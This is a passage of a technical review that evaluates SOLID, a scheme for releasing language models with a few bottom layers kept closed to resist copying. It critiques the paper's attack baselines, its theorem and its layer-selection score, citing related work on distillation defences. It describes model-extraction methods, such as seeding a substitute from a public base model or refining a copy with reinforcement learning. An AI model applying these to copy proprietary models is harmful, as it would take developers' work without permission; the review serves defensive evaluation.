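Huang and colleagues say that SOLID protects a model about as well as closing all of it. They estimated how much an attacker could copy from a fully closed model by training a network with the same architecture from scratch on the attack data. A few tens of millions of tokens are too few to train a working language model, so this replica was bound to do no better than guessing.

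The weak comparison sets SOLID's target at the lowest possible level of recovery, so the target is no easier to meet, and SOLID meets it. But the experiments show equal protection from one closed layer and a fully closed model only against attackers who failed completely in both cases. They provide little evidence about whether the open layers would help an attacker who had some success against a fully closed model.

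Such an attacker would normally fine-tune an existing open model on the victim's answers. *DistillGuard* (2026), a test of defences for models behind APIs, did this by fine-tuning the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers from Qwen3-14B. It tried nine defences of three types on three benchmarks. In 26 of the 27 combinations, the defence barely affected the quality of the copy. The exception was removing the victim's written reasoning, which reduced the attack's effectiveness on a mathematics benchmark to 46% of its undefended level. *DistillGuard* describes its attacker as naive, so a better one might have been more effective.

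In the SOLID paper's benchmark tables, Mistral-7B averages 60.6 and Llama2-7B averages 51.4. Someone who wanted a replacement for Llama2-7B could have downloaded Mistral-7B and had a "recovery ratio" of 118% without querying Llama2-7B at all. The recovery test matters commercially only when the victim is better than the open models an attacker could use instead. In that case, the developer needs to know how good a copy the attacker could make without the open layers, and how much better it would be with them.

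### Attackers who have a close relative of the victim

Starting the substitutes from random values raises a similar problem. If a developer built its private model by fine-tuning a public one, the public model contains an earlier version of every closed layer. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023; published at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy) examined this situation for image classifiers.

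The study tested five ways of placing part of a network in a secure enclave, each represented by a published system. Serdab protects the first four layers, which makes it the closest to SOLID. DarkneTZ protects the last layer, and the other three protect selected weights or layers throughout the network. The victim models were fine-tuned from public models, and the attacker knew which kind of public model to use.

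The attacker started with the public model, replaced its weights with the victim's wherever those were exposed, and trained the resulting model on the victim's answers, which were only labels, such as "cat", without probabilities. The number of images the attacker could have labeled was less than 1% of the size of the victim's training set. Zhang and colleagues also ran a baseline attack on a fully protected victim, starting from the public model without any of the victim's weights.

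The main results covered three networks and four datasets. Each figure below is the average ratio of the copy's accuracy to the baseline copy's, so 1.00 means the exposed weights gave the attacker no advantage.

| Protected part | Copy's accuracy relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.28 |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 4.03 |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 3.92 |
| Largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 3.91 |
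| Random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 3.76 |
| Everything | 1.00 |

Serdab, which protects the first four layers, achieved very little on average. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker's copy of a ResNet18 network reached 93.9% accuracy, compared with 95.9% for the original network and 19.9% for a copy made without any exposed weights. Serdab did better on AlexNet, an older network, where the copy reached 63.6% and the original 83.7%.

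Zhang and colleagues then increased the number of protected layers to see how many they needed to match full protection. They had to protect the entire network in 11 of 12 cases when they started from the input, and 82% of the computation on average when they started from the output. The amount varied so much between networks and datasets that they found no way to predict it without running the attacks. SOLID, by contrast, protects at most 6.25% of the parameters in the four models above and chooses its layers without running an attack.

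Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to dividing the model after fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so the exposed part contains some of what the model learned from private data. Their alternative, TEESlice, divides the model first. It keeps a public network unchanged, trains small additional components on the private data, and places all of them in the enclave. This reduced the relative accuracy of copies to 1.23, with about 5% of the computation in the enclave on average.

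These results come from image classifiers far smaller than Llama2-70B, and the baseline tasks are much simpler than writing text, so they do not prove that SOLID fails on language models. But Huang and colleagues cite the study and still left out an important attack that it identifies. The Llama 2 models in their experiments were the chat versions, which Meta made by fine-tuning base models that it also published. An attacker could have begun with the base model's first layer instead of random numbers, and the replica would very likely have worked well from the start.

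Closing layers better protects a developer that trained its model from scratch and never published a related one, because an attacker would have to adapt a layer from an unrelated model, whose vectors may have a different length and will represent words differently. But many companies fine-tune someone else's open model, and closing a few layers may give them almost no protection. A developer that has published an earlier version of its own model could face the same problem, depending on how much the closed layers have changed since.

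One search in October 2026 for independent re-tests of SCARA or SOLID turned up none, which is too little to conclude that none exist.

### Lessons from other defences against copying

Work on related defences gives reasons for caution. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) re-tested antidistillation sampling, which changes a model's choice of words to make its answers less useful for training a copy. The original evaluation had found that it reduced the copy's accuracy by about 40% and the protected model's own accuracy by 20%.

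Libon and colleagues tested a slightly more resourceful attacker on the same models and the same 5,231 mathematics questions. Deleting repetitive passages from the answers before training recovered much of the lost accuracy. With at least twice as many queries, the attacker recovered almost all of it at the three weakest of the defence's five settings. When the attacker could also choose the first word of each answer, the copy's accuracy rose by about five more percentage points. The defence had looked strong mainly because the attacker in the first evaluation asked each question once and used the answers unedited.

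Libon and colleagues recommend stating, with any claim about a defence, how many queries the attacker may send, how many different prompts the attacker has, and what the interface accepts and returns. The hospital's model looks vulnerable on all three counts. Ordinary use produces both queries and prompts, so staff who sent 10,000 prompts a day would reach half a million in 50 days, and the interface returns complete hidden states. Libon and colleagues treat the attacker's own computing as free, but it is the main expense in attacking a semi-open model, so testers should report it too.

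*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, against models that hide their written reasoning, simple attacks that seem ineffective can become effective once the attacker trains the copy further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. SOLID's replicas may be too damaged to benefit in the same way, because they solved almost no mathematics or programming problems and so would rarely earn a reward. Further training on ordinary public text might still repair them, and someone with the open layers would have good reason to try it.

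### What a convincing test would include

A developer who is considering a semi-open release, or a reader who is judging a claim about one, can check the evidence against this list:

- The test states the attacker's limits: queries, different prompts, computing power, and whether the attacker sees text, probabilities or hidden states. These match the planned release.
- Substitutes start from the closest public relatives of the victim as well as from random values. Relatives include its base model and any earlier versions.
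- A second attacker tries to copy the model without using the open layers, starting from the best open model available. The difference between the two copies is the cost of publishing those layers.
- The budget increases until the copy starts to work or the attack costs about as much as training a comparable model. If the researchers have to stop sooner, they say what fraction of that cost they reached.
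- The attacker knows the defence and adapts to it. This includes tuning the training properly and combining settings, for instance by using SEM before FT-all.
- The same attack succeeds on a model that is known to be easy to recover. Huang and colleagues do include this check, with their tests on models that have only the last layer closed.
- Results appear as absolute scores with the chance level beside them. Loss on ordinary text and the error in the hidden states show whether a copy that still guesses is nevertheless improving.
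- Researchers train the finished copy further, on public text and with reinforcement learning, before they call the attack a failure.
- Some attacks aim at a single valuable or dangerous task instead of a good average score.
- Several runs with different random starting values give similar results, on the model the developer actually intends to release, and at least one group without a stake in the method has repeated them.

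## The proof offered for a transition layer, and its gaps

Huang and colleagues support closing a model's bottom layers with attack experiments and a theorem about a simplified transformer. The experiments cover only a few models and fairly small attacks. A sound theorem that applied to real models would give developers reason to expect the same protection in newer models and against larger attacks.

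Huang and colleagues have described the result more broadly over time, although the theorem still requires infinite depth. In the workshop abstract, they claimed a proof for "an infinitely deep transformer". In the October 2024 preprint, they refer to a deep transformer-based model in the abstract and simply to LLMs in the list of contributions.

### What the theorem claims

Each layer in the simplified transformer computes

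φ(X) = X + AX, where A = softmax( XQ(XK)ᵀ / (√d_Q ‖X‖²) )

X holds the hidden states, and each of its columns is a feature (a position in the vectors). A holds the attention weights, and its row i lists how much weight token i gives to each token in the text. Softmax makes these weights positive and makes each row sum to one, so AX gives every token a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. Q and K are the layer's learned weights. Dividing by √d_Q, where d_Q is the number of columns in Q, and by the squared size of X keeps the scores within a fixed range.

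The model has L of these layers. The closed one is at position αL, where α is between 0 and 1. The attacker has replaced its Q and K with recovered versions and copied all the other layers exactly. Huang and colleagues let L grow without limit and rescale the output to a fixed size. They assume that every Q and K in the victim has a norm (a measure of size) of at most D.

According to Theorem 1, there is a threshold α* between 0 and 1, which depends on D:

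- If α is below α*, the replica gives every token the same vector. This holds for every victim and every input, with probability one over the recovered weights, which are treated as a random draw from a continuous distribution.
- If α is above α*, there is at least one victim that escapes this. Whatever weights the attacker recovers, some input produces vectors that are not all the same.

The threshold is

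α* = log₂( 2 / (1 + β) )

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how fast the differences between tokens can grow from one layer to the next.

| β | α* | Position in a 32-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | About layer 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | About layer 13 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | About layer 2 |

These positions span almost the whole model, so the formula doesn't help a developer who doesn't know β. It is also hard to refute, because some value of β will fit almost any transition found by experiment. For example, when Huang and colleagues attacked versions of Mistral-7B with different layers closed, the transition occurred at the 24th of the model's 32 layers, which corresponds to a β of about 0.19.

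The second half of the theorem is weaker than the first because it concerns a single specially chosen victim model. It therefore does not show that closing a top layer usually fails. The guarantee covers only bottom layers, and Huang and colleagues infer from this in their remarks that closing those layers is more effective.

### How the proof works

The proof follows one feature at a time. Suppose a feature has the values 5, 3 and 1 for three tokens. The shared part is the average, 3, and subtracting it from each value leaves the rest, 2, 0 and −2. The tokens have identical vectors when the rest is zero for every feature.

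According to Lemma 2, the shared part exactly doubles at each layer, because X and AX each contribute it once. According to Lemma 1, the rest grows by a factor of at most 1 + β. With β = 0.5, the shared part in the example becomes 6 and the rest becomes, at its largest, 3, 0 and −3. The ratio of the rest to the shared part therefore falls by at least a quarter per layer, and after 32 layers it is at most about one ten-thousandth of its original value.

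To allow for the replaced layer, Huang and colleagues count the doubling only in the (1 − α)L layers above it, but let the rest grow in all L layers. The ratio of the rest to the shared part is then at most a constant times

(1 + β)^L / 2^((1−α)L) = ( (1 + β) / 2^(1−α) )^L

This goes to zero as L grows if 1 + β < 2^(1−α), or equivalently α < log₂(2/(1 + β)).

For any particular input, some recovered weights might avoid the collapse. Huang and colleagues argue that these weights form a set of measure zero, so a random draw has probability zero of landing in it. They then extend this claim to all texts together, a step that is valid because possible texts can be numbered one by one. In their remarks, they explain that the hidden states grow without limit but settle into a fixed direction, so rescaling the output makes sense. They add that proving α* is positive takes some work, since it could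 have been zero, which would have left no bottom layer with the guarantee.

### Errors in the two lemmas

Two searches found no public reviews of the EMNLP paper by Huang and colleagues, but the searches did not cover replies by other authors. The objections below come from reading the proof in Appendix A, and their algebra is worth rechecking line by line before relying on them.

Lemma 2 requires the columns of A to sum to one, but softmax guarantees this only for the rows. For example, if two tokens have attention weights (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), and a feature is 1 for the first token and 0 for the second, attention produces 0.6 and 0.5. Adding the original values gives 1.6 and 0.5, which sum to 2.1 instead of the 2 that the lemma implies.

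In a real decoder, the lemma fails for every text of more than one token. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is one. Every later token also attends to the first, so the first column of the attention matrix sums to more than one. In the simplified layer, by contrast, tokens can also attend to later ones.

Lemma 1 has a different problem, because Huang and colleagues calculate lengths as if the eigenvectors of A were at right angles. They break the rest down into these eigenvectors, which are directions that A stretches or shrinks without turning. Their calculation would be correct if A were symmetric, but it need not be, since one token can attend strongly to another that attends only weakly to it. For the two-token matrix above, the eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (4, −5), which are not at right angles.

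The error can be large. Suppose a feature is 1 for the first of 100 tokens, −1 for the second and 0 for the other 98. Large weights in Q and K could make half the tokens, including the first, give nearly all their attention to the first token, and the other half, including the second, give nearly all theirs to the second. After the layer, the first two tokens have values of about 2 and −2, 49 others have about 1, and the remaining 49 about −1. The average is still zero, so these values belong entirely to the rest. Its length, the square root of the sum of squares, has grown from 1.4 to about 10.3, a factor of more than seven, while 1 + β is always less than 2.

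### The intact model collapses too

A simpler argument shows that the tokens do converge in this simplified model. Each layer's output can be halved without changing the result, because the final output is rescaled anyway. Each token's new value is then the midpoint between its old value and a weighted average of all the tokens' values. No new value can be above the largest old one or below the smallest, so the gap between the largest and the smallest never widens. The bound D also ensures that every token gives every other token a minimum share of its attention, so the gap shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each layer and disappears in an infinitely deep stack. The recovered layer may have weights above the bound, but it still cannot widen the gap.

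This argument applies equally to the original model. If an input has at least one feature with a positive value for every token, the tokens converge on a positive value for that feature, so the final output is not zero and every token has the same vector. Huang and colleagues treat identical vectors as proof that recovery has failed, but by that standard the original model does not work either.

On these inputs, the replica also gives the same output as the victim. If α is above zero, the number of layers below the replaced one, αL, also grows without limit, so the tokens have already converged when they reach that layer. Averaging identical vectors gives the same vector whatever the weights are. The recovered Q and K therefore have no effect in the limit, and an attacker could fill them with random numbers and still have a perfect copy, which is the opposite of what the theorem is supposed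 to establish.

The original proof has the same problem. If Lemma 2 were true for every layer, the shared part would be 2^L times its starting value regardless of the weights in the replaced layer. In Appendix A, the step that produces α* includes the doubling only for the layers above the replaced one, but a later step includes it for all L layers. If both steps included all L layers, the bound would be ((1 + β)/2)^L, which doesn't contain α, so there would be no threshold.

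Some inputs avoid the collapse at any depth. If one token has the vector a and the other has −a, each gives some share p of its attention to itself and 1 − p to the other, with the same p for both, whatever Q and K are. The layer then returns 2pa and −2pa, which still point in opposite directions. The same happens at every later layer, so the two outputs never become identical, wherever the replaced layer is and whatever weights it has. The theorem excludes only the all-zero input, so its first half is false as written. This has little practical importance because real token vectors are unlikely to cancel exactly. A revised theorem could exclude such inputs, but it would still not explain the collapse of the victim.

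Stating the theorem in terms of rank, the number of independent directions among the tokens' vectors, does not solve the problem. In their 2025 remarks, Huang and colleagues describe the collapsed output as having rank one, and the vectors a and −a meet that description. But if four tokens have the vectors a, −a, b and −b, where a and b point in different directions, and Q and K are zero in every layer except the replaced one, the unreplaced layers leave the vectors unchanged because the vectors average to zero. No choice of weights in the replaced layer can then reduce the rank to one. The appendix's example for the second half of the theorem cannot establish an output of higher rank, because its input already has rank one and a layer of this kind can never raise the rank.

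The simplified model gives a modest reason why early layers might matter more. Layer 1 receives tokens that are quite different from one another, so its attention weights affect which common vector they approach. By layer 25 the tokens may be almost the same, and wrong weights there would do little harm. The harm from wrong weights would shrink gradually with depth, without a threshold. A wrong first layer would also change the mixture of input vectors in the output, but would not necessarily make the output useless.

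### What the simplified layer leaves out

The simplified layer omits the value matrix that a real attention layer applies to the tokens' vectors before averaging them, and the output matrix it applies afterwards. It also omits the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately after attention. In Llama2-7B, the feed-forward block contains about two-thirds of a layer's weights, while Q and K together contain about one-sixth, so the theorem leaves out most of the weights an attacker would have to recover.

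Even a simple value matrix can prevent the collapse. If it multiplies every vector by −0.5 and each token attends equally to all tokens, the layer halves the part the tokens share and leaves their differences unchanged. The differences therefore grow relative to the shared part, and Lemma 2 fails even though the columns of A sum to one.

Yihe Dong, Jean-Baptiste Cordonnier and Andreas Loukas had already described this effect, known as rank collapse, in 2021. They showed that tokens' vectors converge extremely quickly in a network made only of attention layers, and that feed-forward blocks and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, counteract the convergence. The simplified layer has a skip connection, but without a value matrix it cannot reduce the contribution of attention, so its tokens' vectors still converge, though more slowly. A working language model must avoid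 this collapse because it makes different predictions at different points in a text. The simplified model therefore lacks whatever keeps the real victim working, which an attacker would also want to preserve.

The assumption of infinite depth also matters. Even if both lemmas were correct, β = 0.9 would let the ratio of the rest to the shared part fall by as little as 5% per layer. After 32 layers, about 19% of the original ratio could remain, and the tokens would still be easy to tell apart.

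### From identical vectors to a failed attack

A language model whose token vectors were all identical would be seriously flawed, but not necessarily useless. The next token depends only on the last token's vector, and in the simplified model the shared vector depends on the prompt, so different prompts can still lead to different predictions. Huang and colleagues do not derive a benchmark score or a recovery ratio from the theorem.

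The theorem also leaves out the size of the recovery error. Its first half would apply to a substitute whose weights differed from the originals by a millionth, provided the differences were random. Yet Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama2-70B that stores each weight in four bits, and the model still worked despite rounding errors in nearly every weight. Small errors in the bottom layers do not always ruin a model, so a developer needs to know how large an error must be before the replica stops being useful.

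Huang and colleagues tested the effect of small errors by slightly changing the weights in the first layer of Llama2-7B and measuring how far each layer's output moved from its original value. The deviation grew with depth, which they take as evidence that later layers amplify early errors. But hidden states often grow with depth too, and in the simplified model they roughly double at each layer. A deviation can therefore grow in absolute size while shrinking relative to the hidden state. Dividing the deviation by the size of the hidden state at each layer would help show whether the error was becoming more important.

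The theorem also covers only attacks like FT-closed. It does not apply to FT-all, the setting of the main experiments, where the retrained open layers might compensate for an imperfect substitute.

### What the experiments must show on their own

Without the theorem, the attack results are the only support for closing bottom layers. The theorem's "probability one" gives no reason to think those results would hold against an attacker with far more resources, because the theorem has no term for the number of queries or the amount of training.

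A developer also can't tell from a model's number of layers whether closing the bottom ones will protect it. OPT-350M and Phi-1.5 both have 24 layers, but Huang and colleagues found a transition only in Phi-1.5. A developer would have to close the bottom, middle and top layers of a new model in turn and attack each version to find out which layers protect it.

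## How many layers to close, and what users can still fine-tune

Users can't fine-tune a closed layer, so a developer has good reason to close only as many layers as it takes to stop a recovery attack. Huang and colleagues proposed a way to estimate that number and measured how much users could improve a model by training the open layers.

### Fine-tuning above a closed layer

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes Llama2-7B on 10,000 discharge letters of 512 tokens each, with layer 1 closed. Training usually goes through the same letters several times. Nothing the hospital does changes layer 1, so a letter produces the same hidden states there every time. The hospital can therefore send each letter through layer 1 once, save the results and train layers 2 to 32 from the saved file. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, the file takes up

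10,000 × 512 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 42 GB

The hospital's file fits on a laptop, but the largest training set Huang and colleagues used to test customisation had 262,000 examples and would need up to 1.1 TB. The hospital would have to rebuild its file if it edited the letters or the developer changed layer 1.

With the file saved, the hospital can train as often as it likes, with any settings, and needs layer 1 again only to generate text. Reinforcement learning still needs layer 1 during training because the model generates new answers as it trains, and every new token has to pass through that layer. A developer can't let users save this file without also giving SEM attackers what they need.

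If the developer closed layer 32 instead, a saved file would not help, because the hidden states that reach layer 32 change whenever the hospital adjusts the layers below. Every training step would have to go through the closed layer. The hospital would send up its hidden states, get the outputs back, compute the loss, send up the error signal and receive the signal for layer 31. Each pass through the letters would take four transfers of 42 GB, or about 500 GB for three passes. The developer would also have to provide software that sends error signals back through the closed layer. Those signals show how the layer responds to small changes in its input, which could help an attacker.

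Closing the last layers instead of the first made little difference to the fine-tuned model's scores. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-70B with either its first two or its last two layers closed. It scored 62.4 and 62.5 in mathematics, and 93.9 both times in law. The largest gap was in code, 44.0 against 42.4. The researchers presumably had the complete model on their own machines and kept the closed layers fixed, so the test does not show the practical difficulties of closing the last layers.

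### What users cannot change

A hospital might want to add its abbreviations to the vocabulary as single tokens, each of which needs its own vector in the token table. Training normally sets these vectors by passing the error signal back through the layers to the table, but with layer 1 closed, the signal can't reach it. The hospital could estimate each vector, for instance by averaging the vectors of the abbreviation's fragments, but could not train it. Replacing the whole tokeniser to suit another language would be harder still, because layer 1 has learned to work with the old tokens.

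Some lighter methods of fine-tuning also depend on the bottom of the model. Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues (2024), in *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations*, describe where several of them attach:

- Soft prompts are trained vectors that go in front of the user's text, at the level of the token table. They sit below layer 1, so the hospital can't train them.
- Prefix-tuning adds trained vectors at every layer. The hospital can use it from layer 2 upwards.
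- LoRA adds small trainable matrices, usually in every layer, and leaves the original weights unchanged. This also works from layer 2 upwards.

Losing soft prompts probably matters little. Hanke and colleagues consider them sufficient for simple tasks, but recommend LoRA for moderately difficult ones and full fine-tuning for complex ones. If harder tasks generally need more trainable weights, closing extra layers will most affect users with hard tasks.

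The hospital also can't compress the whole model. It can store layers 2 to 32 with fewer bits per weight, or remove some of them and retrain the others. But it can't shrink layer 1, and the remaining layers must still accept vectors of 4,096 numbers. It could train a small separate model on the semi-open model's answers, but a developer would struggle to tell that from a copying attack and might well forbid it in the licence.

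### How much fine-tuning improved the models

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five models for six kinds of tasks. The training sets ranged from 62,000 examples for alignment, which here means writing answers that people prefer, to 262,000 for mathematics. They used LoRA on the two 7B models and a compressed version of Llama2-70B, and fully fine-tuned Phi-2 and Phi-1.5. The table gives the results for the Llama 2 models. The alignment scores are GPT-4's ratings out of ten, and the others are out of 100.

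| Domain | 7B, fully closed | 7B, one layer closed | 7B, all open | 70B, fully closed | 70B, two layers closed | 70B, all open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20.2 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 53.2 | 62.4 | 64.1 |
| Code | 13.8 | 21.4 | 21.3 | 24.9 | 44.0 | 44.6 |
| Medicine | 36.9 | 46.5 | 47.6 | 53.7 | 62.7 | 63.4 |
| Law | 51.8 | 90.8 | 90.5 | 79.6 | 93.9 | 94.2 |
| Finance | 38.7 | 82.0 | 84.1 | 55.6 | 87.5 | 88.2 |
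| Alignment | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.4 |

Closing one or two layers barely lowered scores after fine-tuning. Across the five models and six domains, the semi-open version scored at most 4% below the fully open one in 29 of 30 cases. The exception was Mistral-7B on code, where the semi-open version scored 43.2 and the fully open one 46.1. Sometimes the semi-open version scored slightly higher, probably by chance, since the 7B models had only one training run each. For the Llama and Mistral models, "fully open" means that LoRA could act on every layer, so only the Phi results compare SOLID with full fine-tuning.

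The gains over closed models look much larger. In law, Huang and colleagues report that SOLID improves on both SAP-DP and the fully closed model by about 10% on Llama2-70B, 35% on the 7B models and 1% on Phi-2. These percentages are roughly differences in points. For example, Llama2-70B scored 93.9 with SOLID, 83.4 with SAP-DP and 79.6 when fully closed.

The size of the gain depends on how the fully closed model was "customised". The appendix does not explain this, but the scores suggest that it was not fine-tuned at all. On all five models, the fully closed mathematics score matches the original model's to two decimal places, and the code scores of both Llama models match too. The large gains therefore seem to come from comparing a fine-tuned model with one that was not fine-tuned.

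If the developer of a closed model offered a fine-tuning API that trains every layer, users might match the scores in the "all open" column. A semi-open model would give them more control over training than the API, but these results give no reason to expect better scores.

The SAP-DP baseline has a similar problem. On Llama2-7B, its scores equal the fully closed ones in five domains and differ by 0.01 in the sixth. Training that changed the model would be very unlikely to leave five scores the same to two decimal places, so either the training had no effect or the table repeats the original model's scores. SAP-DP also adds noise, so even where its scores differ, they don't isolate the effect of having fewer layers to train.

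The law results need particular care because the training data and the ten test tasks come from the same collection, LegalBench, and most of the test tasks have yes-or-no answers. The original Llama2-7B's score of 51.8 is therefore close to what guessing would produce, and some of the rise to 90.8 may come from learning what kind of answer to give. Phi-2 improved only from 56.5 to 57.2 even with every layer open, so its 1% gain is weak evidence about the effect of closing layers. In finance, the appendix gives two scores for the fully closed Llama2-70B, 37.5 and 55.6, so the gain from SOLID is either 50 or 32 points.

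Users can also adapt a closed model through prompts, such as by including worked examples. Hanke and colleagues compared this with training an open model, using private examples for both. Both approaches had to provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one example can affect the result. When classifying the sentiment of film reviews, GPT-4 Turbo with prompts scored 95.9% and Llama 3 8B with LoRA scored 96.0%. Conversation summaries were scored by their overlap with a reference summary, and the open model BART-Large scored 39.1, while the much larger closed model GPT-3 Davinci scored 31.8.

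For the summaries, 10,000 queries to the closed model cost $666, while training the open model and running the same number of queries cost less than $5. Much of the difference came from the privacy method, which sent every query to the closed model with 100 different prompts, so a user who did not need differential privacy would pay far less for the closed model. Hanke and colleagues did not test a semi-open model, but its users could apply LoRA to the open layers and would probably get much of the same benefit.

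### Choosing the number of layers without running an attack

A developer could find the right number of layers by closing one, attacking the model, closing another and attacking again. That is expensive for a large model, so Huang and colleagues use a score that needs no training. They call it recovery difficulty (RD), or "distillation difficulty" in the 2025 version:

RD(I) = E[ ℓ( f(X; θ₀(I)), Y ) ]

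Here I is the set of closed layers, and θ₀(I) is the set of weights the attacker starts with, which are the model's weights with those in the closed layers replaced by random numbers. ℓ is the loss of the model with these starting weights when it predicts the correct text Y from the input X, and E is an average over texts and random starting values. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss means better predictions.

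The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect about 1,500 samples, half from MMLU and half from Alpaca.
2. Replace every layer with random weights and calculate the average loss, RD([L]).
3. Replace only the first layer, then the first two, and so on, each time averaging the loss over the samples and three sets of random weights.
4. Stop at the smallest number of layers whose loss is at least (1 − ε) RD([L]). With ε = 0.05, this means 95% of the fully random model's loss.

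Testing one candidate takes 4,500 passes through the model. Repeating the standard attack three times on the smaller models takes 765,000 training passes, each requiring about three times as much compute as a testing pass. Scoring a candidate therefore takes roughly 500 times less compute than attacking it.

A model that gave all 32,000 tokens in Llama2-7B's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4. The fully random model does slightly worse, with a loss of 11.19, because its predictions are uneven and often give the correct token a probability below 1/32,000. The developer therefore needs a loss of at least 0.95 × 11.19 = 10.63. The appendix lists the losses for several numbers of closed layers, shown here beside those for Phi-2.

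| Bottom layers replaced | Llama2-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.87 | 9.14 |
| 2 | 11.75 | 10.07 |
| 10 | 11.65 | 10.14 |
| All 32 | 11.19 | 11.32 |
| Loss required (95% of the row above) | 10.63 | 10.75 |

One random layer is enough to bring Llama2-7B's loss to 10.87, so the procedure stops there. Another table gives 11.11 for the same layer, which also passes.

Phi-2 does not fit the rule. Huang and colleagues closed two of its layers, but randomizing two layers produces only 89% of the fully random model's loss, short of the required 95%. Even ten layers would fall short. A developer would have to raise ε from 0.05 to at least 0.11 for the rule to select two layers.

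The figures for Phi-1.5 are also inconsistent. The appendix lists the fully random model's loss as 9.33 in one table and 11.26 in another. Closing one layer is enough to pass the test with the lower value, but three are needed with the higher one. The published design closes two layers, which matches neither result.

Huang and colleagues also varied ε from 0.05 to 1 and found that recovery changed little. This was inevitable for Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, because closing one layer already passes the test at 0.05, a larger ε only makes the test easier, and the procedure can't close fewer than one layer. A smaller ε would have been more informative. Based on the table, an ε of 0.02 would require closing two layers of Llama2-7B.

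### The argument behind the score

RD measures the loss before an attack, but a developer wants to know the loss afterwards. Huang and colleagues connect the two with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a known point:

loss after attack = loss before attack + O(‖θ_FT − θ₀‖)

The last term is an error that depends on how far training moves the weights from their starting values θ₀ to their final values θ_FT. They argue that this distance is small in a large network, so the loss before the attack can be used in place of the loss after it.

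If that were true, every attack would produce a replica about as bad as the model with random layers, but their own results contradict this. With only the 21st layer of Llama2-7B replaced by random weights, the loss was 8.86, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 7,000 for the correct token. After the attack, the replica scored 49.4% on MMLU, against 45.8% for the original model. Training had made a useless model able to answer exam questions, so the change in loss can't have been negligible.

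The estimate of the distance is also weak. It comes from theory about single-layer networks, where the distance is on the order of |D|/√N, with |D| the number of training samples and N the number of weights, so it grows with the attacker's data. For Llama2-7B, √N is about 82,000, which makes |D|/√N about 0.6 for 51,000 samples and about 6 for the 500,000 samples in the largest attack. These values leave out an unknown constant, so they aren't the actual distance, but they don't justify treating it as zero.

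Even a short distance would be inconclusive. A very large network can learn its training examples well while each weight changes only slightly, because many small changes add up.

RD does not depend on how much data or computing power the attacker has. A high score means that the attacker starts with a badly damaged model, but only experiments can show whether the attacker can repair it.

### How well the score predicts recovery

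Huang and colleagues attacked models with different layers closed and compared the results with RD. Across four models and several groups of benchmarks, the Pearson correlation between the two ranged from −0.80 to −0.98, where −1 means that one quantity falls in a perfectly straight line as the other rises and 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship. Layers that caused a higher loss when replaced were generally harder to recover.

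Most of this correlation comes from the difference between the bottom and top layers. On Llama2-7B, a random layer near the input gives a loss of around 11 and the attack fails, while one near the output gives about 3 and the attack largely succeeds. Any score that separated bottom layers from top layers would correlate well with recovery.

SOLID has to distinguish more finely between candidates that are all near the input. For the eight closed sets nearest the input in Llama2-7B, the correlation calculated from the appendix is about +0.4, in the wrong direction. All eight replicas performed at the level of guessing, so the differences between them are mostly noise, and the experiments do not show whether RD can distinguish a barely adequate design from a much safer one.

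The 95% threshold does not carry over well between models either. Replacing the 27th layer of Mistral-7B gave 92% of the fully random model's loss, yet the replica recovered about 50% of the original's average score, compared with 26% when every layer was closed. Phi-2 with two bottom layers closed reached 89%, but its replica recovered 29%, close to the 26% for a fully closed model. A developer would have to run attacks on a new model to find its threshold.

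The score predicted recovery much less well on OPT-350M. Huang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.33, and the averages in their appendix give about −0.45. They split the model's 24 layers into twelve pairs and closed one pair at a time. Closing the second pair from the bottom gave the highest loss, 9.32, but also the highest recovery, 91%. Closing pairs near the middle protected the model best, though the replicas still recovered about 81%.

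These percentages overstate the attacker's success because OPT-350M itself scores not far above guessing on many of the benchmarks. Its replica recovered 61% even with every layer closed. Still, closing any single pair of layers gave much less protection than closing all of them.

Huang and colleagues conclude that their method is unsuitable for smaller models. Replacing the bottom pair produced only 54% of the fully random model's loss, so a developer following the rule would at least have gone on to close more layers. The tests included only one model of this size, so it is unclear whether the problem lies in the number of weights, the design or the training, and therefore which other models might share it.

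### Closing less than a layer, or more than one

Huang and colleagues also closed different amounts of Llama2-7B, from a single matrix in what appears to be the first layer up to the whole model, and attacked each version with FT-all. The recovery figures below are the replica's mean score divided by the original's. Guessing alone would give 31.4%.

| Closed part | Share of weights | Loss before attack | Recovery |
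|---|---|---|---|
| Key matrix (K) | 0.25% | 1.96 | 84.9% |
| Query and key matrices (Q and K) | 0.5% | 1.93 | 85.6% |
| All four attention matrices | 1% | 8.66 | 56.3% |
| One whole layer | 3% | 10.87 | 29.5% |
| Two layers | 7% | 11.75 | 29.9% |
| 16 layers | 50% | 11.57 | 30.1% |
| All layers | 100% | 11.19 | 31.4% |

Recovery falls to the level of guessing once a whole layer is closed. The main text gives the drop as 85% to 22%, but the appendix supports 29.5% rather than 22%.

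Closing only Q and K gave almost no protection, although the theorem predicts that random Q and K in a bottom layer will ruin a copy. With random Q and K, the loss was only 1.93 before any training, so the model still predicted text fairly well. The damage came from also randomizing the value and output matrices, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The amount that had to be closed varied between models, so a developer can't apply a fixed percentage to a new one. Closing about 100 million weights, less than half of one layer, was enough for Mistral-7B. Llama2-7B is almost the same size but needed a full layer closed, about 200 million weights. Phi-1.5 needed about 7% of its weights closed, compared with 3% for Llama2-7B.

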